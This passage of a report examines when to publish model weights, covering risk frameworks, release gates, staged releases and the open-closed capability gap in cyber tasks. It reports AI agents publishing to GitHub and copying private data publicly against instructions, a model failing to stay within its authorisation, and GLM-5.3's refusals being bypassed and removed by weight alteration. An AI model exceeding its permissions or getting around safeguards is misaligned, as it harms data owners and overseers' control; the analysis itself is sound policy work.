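- **Enabling capability:** what the model can contribute to a harmful plan. For open weights, this means after further training by a well-resourced attacker.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. Publishing the weights worsens the environment and multiplies the threat sources, even though the model is the same. Tse and colleagues therefore want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than hosted ones. For example, if the limit on some test of dangerous knowledge were 70 for a hosted model, it might be 50 for an open-weight one.

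Those numbers are only an illustration, since the framework contains no formula and recommends a holistic judgement. This leaves room for circumstances that a formula would miss, but two careful reviewers could reach different answers about the same model. The answer places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Assessment | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have stripped of safeguards or trained to do harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of problems |
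| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take further measures | Release in stages, admit only vetted researchers or approved uses, or offer hosted access while deciding about the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a line that the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The condition for the green zone is demanding because it covers altered versions of a model as well as the original. Hosted and open-weight models differ most in the yellow zone. A host can often manage a yellow model by checking who its customers are and filtering what they send. A publisher loses these measures by publishing the weights, so a yellow model's weights should not yet go to the public. Z.ai took this approach with its model GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners.

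Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever something important changes, such as the training data, the tools a model can use, or the way it is released. A company that has safely hosted a model for a year therefore cannot simply reuse last year's results when it decides to publish the weights.

If a developer learns after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, it can no longer suspend the model. Tse and colleagues instead suggest responses across the wider ecosystem. Hosting sites can remove the model and its derivatives. The developer can study misuse of comparable hosted models to guess what people are doing with downloaded copies. Society can strengthen its defences against the specific harm, for instance by having companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. These measures may reduce the damage, but they mostly depend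 on organisations that had no part in the decision to publish.

### How company rules treat publication

The current version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, requires extra tests when Meta is considering publishing a model's weights. Meta must train the model further in the dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do, and must test safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model. The framework uses the word "irreversible" for catastrophic outcomes, such as a deadly attack, and does not treat the irreversibility of publishing weights as a separate reason for caution.

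Meta's earlier rules barred it from releasing a model that reached the high-risk threshold. The 2026 version lets it deploy one if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Meta's example of sufficient safeguards is a model that gives safe responses to at least 80% of questions on a test about biological weapons, and to at least 40% when testers try to get around its refusals. These figures may be defensible for a hosted model with other protections, but they would mean very little for published weights, given how easily Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from gpt-oss. If Meta applies its retraining requirement strictly, it will hardly ever be able to publish a high-risk model, because no known safeguard reliably survives an attacker who retrains the model.

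Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) adds that Meta had just published a different model, Muse Glimmer, and expected to release a version of Muse Spark within weeks. Meta's framework requires it to update its public risk report "promptly" when it turns a closed model into an open one, so the update can come after publication. If the report appeared a week after the weights, outsiders who found a serious mistake in it could no longer prevent the release.

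OpenAI's researchers addressed irreversibility more directly in the gpt-oss study. They gave extra weight to the comparison with existing technology because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. This conclusion is slightly odd, because the comparison can make a release look either more or less acceptable, whereas the inability to intervene is a reason for caution either way.

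The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, treated weights mainly as something to protect from theft, because anyone who obtains them may be able to remove the safeguards. The same reasoning applies to publication, since published weights are as hard to recall as stolen ones.

### Building a release gate

A release gate is a point at which named people must approve stated evidence before access widens. Özcan and colleagues want release decisions to depend on demonstrated safety and context instead of ideology or precedent. A gate can help, provided nobody can bypass it. Microsoft's researchers published WizardLM-2 without a required test because they forgot it. It would be safer if the software that uploads the weights could not run until the required people had recorded their approval.

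**The exact file and licence.** The approval should name the licence and give the file's hash, which identifies the file's exact contents. The release software should upload only a file with that hash. Otherwise engineers may publish a different checkpoint from the one reviewers approved. For gpt-oss, OpenAI ran its worst-case study on a near-final checkpoint and used the release version for the measurements in its model card. The study describes the two as similarly capable, which is probably good enough when the results are far below a threshold. If the results are close to a threshold, the developer should repeat the study on the final file. If the developer also publishes a compressed version, that file needs its own tests.

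The reviewers should approve the licence at the same time, because some licences, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable. A developer can start with a restrictive licence and relax it later, but not the reverse. The letter-writing company started from somebody else's weights, so it must also check that the original licence allows it to publish a derivative.

Before anyone sees a score, the company should write down which attacker it has in mind, which models it will compare with its own, and what result would stop the release. The tests should include versions trained by people who are seriously trying to make the model harmful, and someone outside the company should repeat at least some of the tests. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive tests for models that exceed the best closed ones, and simpler checks for models well below them. A modest model for answering letters would probably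 need only the simpler checks.

The original developer should not count on others to do the testing later. Casper and colleagues point out that testing altered versions of a model takes so much computing power that it is difficult to test the thousands of models on a hosting site.

**Who can approve or veto.** At Meta, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model for deployment. In August 2026, the newsletter Sources reported that Meta was authorizing a new, independent board committee to approve the safety criteria for releases and audit whether releases meet them. This is an improvement because the committee's members are presumably not responsible for meeting a launch date. But an audit that finds a breach after the weights are public comes too late for that model, so an independent reviewer of an open-weight release needs the power to veto it before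 publication.

A team can easily give too many reviewers a veto. At the error rate used earlier for judges of a release, a group of five reviewers with vetoes will mistakenly block a good model 58% of the time, and a group of two about 29% of the time. It may be best to have two, for example one for safety and one for privacy and legal questions, and to require a reviewer who vetoes a release to name the missing evidence or the limit the model has exceeded, so that the team knows what to fix.

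The UK AI Security Institute notes that a developer can slow the spread of a harmful model by halting downloads and can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Both go faster if the developer has a recovery plan. Before publication, it should decide who can order a withdrawal, find out whom to contact at the main hosting sites, and draft a warning to users. It should also keep the data and software needed to train a corrected version. Reviewers should assume that some copies will remain and refuse any release that is acceptable only if the developer can get every copy back.

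**Private data and the wrong checkpoint.** A company can also cause harm by publishing files by accident. A training folder may contain customers' letters, passwords for the company's servers, and a dozen checkpoints with similar names. The company should start with an empty folder and copy in only the files on an approved list, such as the weights, the tokenizer, the settings, the licence and the model card. It should then upload them to a new repository. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub keep earlier versions of files, so making an old private repository public may reveal a password that an engineer deleted months ago.

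The weights may contain private text. To check, the company can give the model the first half of a customer's letter and see whether it produces the rest. If the model reproduces none of 3,000 letters chosen at random from 200,000, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, which still allows for up to about 200 letters. The company has all the letters and a computer can compare the results, so it should test every one. Even then, someone outside the company might find a prompt that extracts letters the test missed.

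Finally, a colleague who did not prepare the release should download the files from a private page, check the hash and run a few ordinary requests. This takes perhaps an hour and would catch the most embarrassing mistakes.

A gate can also stop a hosted release. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI could have withdrawn the hosted model after release, but it could not have undone what the model had already done on other people's computers. Stopping the release kept open the chance to correct the model and try again. The same finding would be an even stronger reason to stop an open-weight release.

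### When an agent can publish

Companies increasingly let AI agents write code, run experiments and upload the results. An agent with the right password may be able to publish the company's weights with a single command, much as it would save a file to an internal server, but only the public upload is permanent.

Telling an agent not to publish isn't enough to prevent publication. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had posted publicly on GitHub against its instructions. In the Hugging Face attack that month, agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Even rare failures matter. If a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and one task in 100,000 ends in an unwanted publication, the company can expect one about every ten days.

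Monitoring may also be too slow, because an agent can finish an upload before anyone notices, and people downloaded WizardLM-2 within hours of its release. The company should make publication impossible without a separate approval. The agent can assemble the files, run the tests and draft the model card, but it should not have the password for the public account. A person who has that password checks the evidence and approves the hash of the exact file to be published, so the approval no longer applies if the agent changes the file.

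The agent's general permission to work on a project should not count as approval to publish, and neither should a message from another agent. The company also has to block other ways the agent could publish, such as using an employee's personal account or opening its own account over an unrestricted internet connection.

If staff must separately approve hundreds of harmless uploads a day, they will soon approve them without looking. A company can avoid this by letting agents save freely to internal servers and asking for approval only when something would become public. Most teams publish weights or datasets rarely enough that a person can examine each release properly.

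## Does releasing in stages reduce the risk?

A developer that releases a model in stages may start with a few partners, then admit paying customers and finally publish the weights, or it may publish a small version of the model before a large one. Waiting between steps does not by itself make a model any safer. To be useful, a stage has to do at least some of the following:

1. Produce information that bears on the next step and that the developer could not have got as well beforehand.
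2. Give defenders time. People who can reduce the harm, such as programmers who repair vulnerable software, need access or a warning early enough to finish some of the work.
3. Leave a real chance of stopping. The weights must still be private when the stage ends, and the developer must be willing to withhold them if the results are bad.

Information from a staged release is of little use to a developer that will publish the model whatever it learns, but the extra time can still help defenders.

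### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only the smallest version at first. Solaiman describes how it released the model in four sizes over nine months, while its own staff and outside partners studied the possible harms. The versions had about 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion weights.

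A developer cannot publish weights to just 1% of the world, but releasing smaller models first partly solves this problem. OpenAI could watch how strangers used a weaker model outside its control while keeping the strongest one private. Each release was irreversible only for the version it made public.

OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no strong evidence of actual misuse. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated news articles out of 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest, so by this measure the final increase in size added much less credibility than the previous one. By fine-tuning GPT-2, researchers at the Middlebury Institute confirmed that published weights could be used to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI also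 built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone.

GPT-2's staged release therefore did well at producing information, and defenders got some use out of the nine months. OpenAI had a real chance to stop at first, but that chance shrank in August 2019, when two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the largest model, trained with an estimated $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI could still have withheld its own file after that, but people could already download something very similar.

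### Two stages that ended in leaks

Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI opened hosted access to the model in 2022, so anything the company might have learned from further hosted use would have come too late to affect publication. Stability AI had intended to publish the weights anyway, so the leak probably affected when they became public more than whether they did.

Meta lost control over the distribution of LLaMA, a family of language models it announced in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. By mid-March, hobbyists were running compressed versions on laptops.

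When a developer gives the weights to selected recipients, a leak becomes more likely as their number grows. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given week, independently of the others. With ten recipients, the chance of a leak that week is about 1%. With 1,000 it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A developer has a better chance of being able to stop the release if outsiders test the model on machines the developer controls. Even this does not guarantee that it can stop, as Stability AI discovered.

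### GLM-5.3: two weeks in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai opened hosted access to GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai said it wanted more time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Concordia AI had written its framework for open-weight releases with Z.ai.

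Z.ai's own tests measure two skills separately. CyberGym mainly measures whether a model can find and confirm a flaw in a program. ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure whether it can turn a flaw into a working attack, called an exploit.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
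| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

A high CyberGym score is less alarming than it sounds. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that in the paper introducing the test, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. The exploit scores are more worrying because they rose so fast.

Outsiders could use the model during the two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and an API, both available from launch. Z.ai reserved only the most sensitive cyber functions for vetted partners. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the refusal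 training could be released with the weights.

When Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, little had visibly changed. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives the same cyber scores as the launch announcement and doesn't describe any safety tests. Extra refusal training might not change those scores, so Z.ai may have done a lot of work that outsiders cannot see. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) concludes that nobody outside the company can judge what the delay achieved.

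GLM-5.2 came out under the permissive MIT licence. The GLM-5.3 licence is similar, but it requires some large companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. The requirement applies to companies that sell access to models and have, with their affiliates, more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. The review could keep a careless large company from hosting the model, but it does not affect small hosts or criminals. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, came out a day earlier under the plain MIT licence.

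Defenders benefited more than the model card suggests, though mostly from work done before the launch. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two universities and six Chinese security companies or laboratories that had tested the model with Z.ai. Z.ai counted 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* adds that only 53 findings were public at launch, while Z.ai kept the rest secret and notified the projects affected. Such secrecy is normal because it lets programmers repair a flaw before attackers hear of it, but security researchers commonly allow about 90 days for the repair. A project notified on 14 August would by that custom have had until 12 November, but anyone could download the model and look for the same flaw from 28 August.

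It is impossible to know whether Z.ai would have stopped. When it announced the delay, it also gave an approximate publication date, and it did not say what result would make it withhold the weights. A company can still change its mind after promising to publish, but doing so would do some damage to its reputation.

Publishing GLM-5.2's weights in June had also limited what the delay could achieve. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, and all of its improvement came from further training. Anyone with enough skill, computing power and training tasks could have improved the June model in similar ways. Few people have those resources, so the delay still had some value. But tests of GLM-5.2 as published would have greatly underestimated what the base model could learn to do.

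### What testers found after the weights were public

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Based on a combination of its cyber tests, CAISI put the model about four months behind the American frontier, which included systems available only to vetted users.

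Anthropic published its own assessment on 29 September. In isolated test environments, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits against the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April, produced 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and an earlier Claude model never did. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in drivers for wireless and graphics hardware, a month after Z.ai's two-week stage had ended. Defenders had evidently not found everything the model could find, and two weeks would hardly have been enough time to do so.

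GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request, but simple techniques got around its refusals in most of Anthropic's attempts. Anthropic also altered the model's weights to weaken its refusals. This cut the refusal rate from above 90% to about 2% or 3% on two of three sets of harmful requests, and the model kept broadly similar scientific abilities. Within days of the launch, several outside developers had released their own altered versions. If Z.ai spent its two weeks on refusal training, these versions soon made much of that work irrelevant.

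Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It competes with Z.ai, sells hosted models whose main safety advantage is that nobody can download them, and wants governments to test models like this one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had a similar interest when he warned on 17 August that such open models would probably speed up attacks. Anthropic says its capability results broadly match those of CAISI, which sells nothing, though it is an agency of a government that regards Chinese AI as a rival.

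The security company Irregular tested the officially released weights in 13 simulated attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source code and had the model look for them. Code memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Comparing altered code with a memorized original is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. Irregular saw the same reliance on memorized code in closed models, so it may distort absolute scores more than comparisons between models.

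All of this concerns what the model can do. None of these testers measured how many real attacks followed from publication.

### The case that publication helps defenders

Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 as a tool for people the American companies leave out. It argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should not depend on a few closed providers for advanced defences. Through its Open Source Shield programme, it offers to audit selected projects and give defenders access to its models.

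The complaint about dependence has some basis. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. Axios reports that it used GLM-5.2 instead. A defender investigating an attack often asks the same questions as an attacker, and the provider of a hosted model has to guess which one it is serving. A defender who runs the weights privately does not depend on that guess, and does not have to send another company details of an unfixed flaw.

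KIberblick adds that publication may help attackers less than the headlines suggest. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and even its most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes. Anyone who can afford the hardware to run it could also pay for a subscription to a hosted model. This seems right about cost, but subscribers face screening and may be banned. Attackers can also rent hardware, and the smaller Flash model is already capable. In one Anthropic experiment, a researcher gave Flash public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

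Defenders can get most of the benefit without immediate publication. A company can audit projects and notify programmers while it keeps the weights private, as Z.ai did. Publication adds privacy and freedom from refusals, which matter most to defenders whom hosted services turn away. A vetted-access programme could serve some of these people in the meantime, although the developer would then decide who deserves protection.

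### Mythos Preview and Mistral Large 4

Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview private when it introduced the model on 7 April 2026. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that the company withheld the model from general sale and set up Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations used it for defence. Kumari reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure comes from Anthropic, and vulnerabilities still have to be repaired after they are found.

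This release does well on all three tests. Anthropic could see how trusted users used the model, defenders could start work months before comparable weights were public, and the company could have ended access at any time. Claude Fable 5, the public release that followed in June, was also a hosted service, so Anthropic could still have partly corrected a mistake there. The drawback was that Anthropic decided whose software got early protection, and a hospital's software supplier outside the programme had to wait.

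Mistral's stage resembled Z.ai's. On 6 October the company opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API, where it monitored use and automatically blocked malicious requests. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* describes a second, private API on which security companies and state authorities could study the model's cyber abilities in more depth. Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October.

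Mistral published the model's weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The company concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, and says it adjusted the safeguards in response. It also reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest figure it had measured among open models. These results come from Mistral, and the refusal figure applies to the model before anyone alters it.

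The private testing gave Mistral a good opportunity to learn, but Mistral was still training the model during the preview and expected the published version to be better. Outside testers therefore tested a somewhat weaker model than the one Mistral permanently released. If they found nothing wrong on 10 October, that would be less reassuring about weights that improved for another week or two.

Mistral had also named the publication date in advance, which makes stopping harder. It wants the release to be irreversible and regards the loss of control as part of the product. Pierre Stock, one of its executives, told Journal du Net that nobody will be able to cut users off from a model whose weights exist all over the internet. This is a serious advantage for a European customer who saw the US government suspend Claude Fable 5 in June.

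### What is missing for comparison

No strong evidence of misuse appeared while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages. The staged release may have prevented misuse, GPT-2 may never have been good enough to be worth misusing, or people may have misused it in places OpenAI did not look. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had published the largest version in February 2019, which no one can observe.

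The other cases also lack a comparison group, which is needed to show that staging reduced the number of attacks, though not to establish dates, leaks, test scores or the appearance of altered GLM-5.3 models within days. Comparing staged releases with immediate ones would not settle the question, because developers hold back the models they consider dangerous. Staged models might therefore be associated with more attacks even if every stage helped.

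The completed staged releases of GPT-2, GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4 all ended in publication, but three cases are too few to show that developers never meant to stop. Even if developers stopped one release in ten, the chance of three publications in a row would be 0.9³, or about 73%. A written stopping rule would be better evidence that a release could really be stopped than the number of cancelled releases.

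Researchers could measure some effects directly. Z.ai had notified many projects by mid-August. They could count how many of these repaired the reported flaws before 28 August, and compare them with projects that learned of similar flaws only after that date. If attackers exploited, say, 2% of the flaws in the early group within six months and 5% in the late group, the warning probably helped. The two groups would have to be alike in popularity and staffing, since attackers prefer popular software and well-staffed projects repair flaws faster. A better test would be for a developer with more projects than it can audit at once to choose at random which to audit first.

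### How long before someone else publishes

Private weights protect people only until somebody publishes an equally capable model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, estimates how long this takes. The institute tested leading open-weight models on cyber tasks and compared their release dates with those of closed models that had done about as well. It found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

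The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes mainly from simulated company networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI regards the networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and they contain no active defenders. It also did not tune the open models for these tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

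CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched that model's cyber abilities with those of Opus 4.6, and CAISI's later estimate for GLM-5.3 was again about four months. These figures agree quite well, even though the two institutes use different combinations of tests.

For a company that keeps its weights private, the lag is a reasonable guide to how much time a limited release can gain. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days later, on 28 August. The two models did about equally well on the Chrome test, so the head start for that skill lasted less than five months. But Mythos 5, released in June, still scored far higher than GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's own exploit tests, so using a single lag for all cyber skills is a simplification.

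The lag between closed and open-weight models can also change. A leak could end a closed model's head start at once, and distillation from a hosted model might shorten it. Open-weight developers could lengthen the lag by holding back their weights, since AISI measures it between release dates. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April.

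A developer that intends to publish its weights needs to estimate how long it will be until another developer publishes a comparable open model. Closed models do not count, because their weights stay private. Nobody has measured this interval well. According to Z.ai's figures, the ExploitBench scores of leading open-weight models rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 in June to 32.2% for Kimi K3 in July and 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August. At that pace, if one developer held back its weights for a year, others would probably publish a similar model long before the year ended. A delay of a few months may be realistic, or longer if several developers agree to wait.

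A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle and urges governments to focus on tightening cybersecurity. If that is right, the months before publication are more valuable, because tightening security takes time. If a comparable open model appears after four months, or about 122 days, defenders would have to report a flaw within the first 32 days to leave the customary 90 for repairing it. If it appears after seven months, they would have about 123 days to report the flaw. For Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, the last day to report a flaw and still leave 90 days was 30 May. Many programmers repair flaws in less than 90 days, but their users then have to install the repair, which takes some hospitals and factories months.
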